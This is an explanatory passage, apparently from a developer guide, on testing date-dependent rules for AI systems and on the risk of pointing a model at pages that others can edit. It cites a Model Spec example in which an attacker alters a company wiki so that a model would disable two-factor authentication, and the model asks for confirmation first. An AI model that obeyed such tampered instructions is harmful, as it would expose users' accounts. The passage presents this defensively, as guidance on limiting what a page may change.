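Testing a time-dependent rule also takes work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes collecting difficult prompts to measure how well models follow each principle. To test the newspaper's rule, a developer would want to ask the same question with the date set to August 31, September 1, November 30 and December 1, and once with no date. The answers should change only when the rule does. The developer should retest when the provider replaces the model, since the new one may treat a missing date differently.

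A dishonest customer can also use precise dates to work out which false date would win a refund. Honest customers need those dates, so the shop shouldn't hide them. Instead, its own software should check the date before it pays.

Naming a page to check creates another risk, because someone could tamper with it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki that an attacker has altered. Because the instructions would turn off two-factor authentication, the model asks for confirmation before following them. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what the page is allowed to change. The pharmacy's assistant could take new opening hours from the website without asking anyone, but if the page lowered the minimum age for buying a medicine, the assistant should keep the old limit until the developer confirmed the change.
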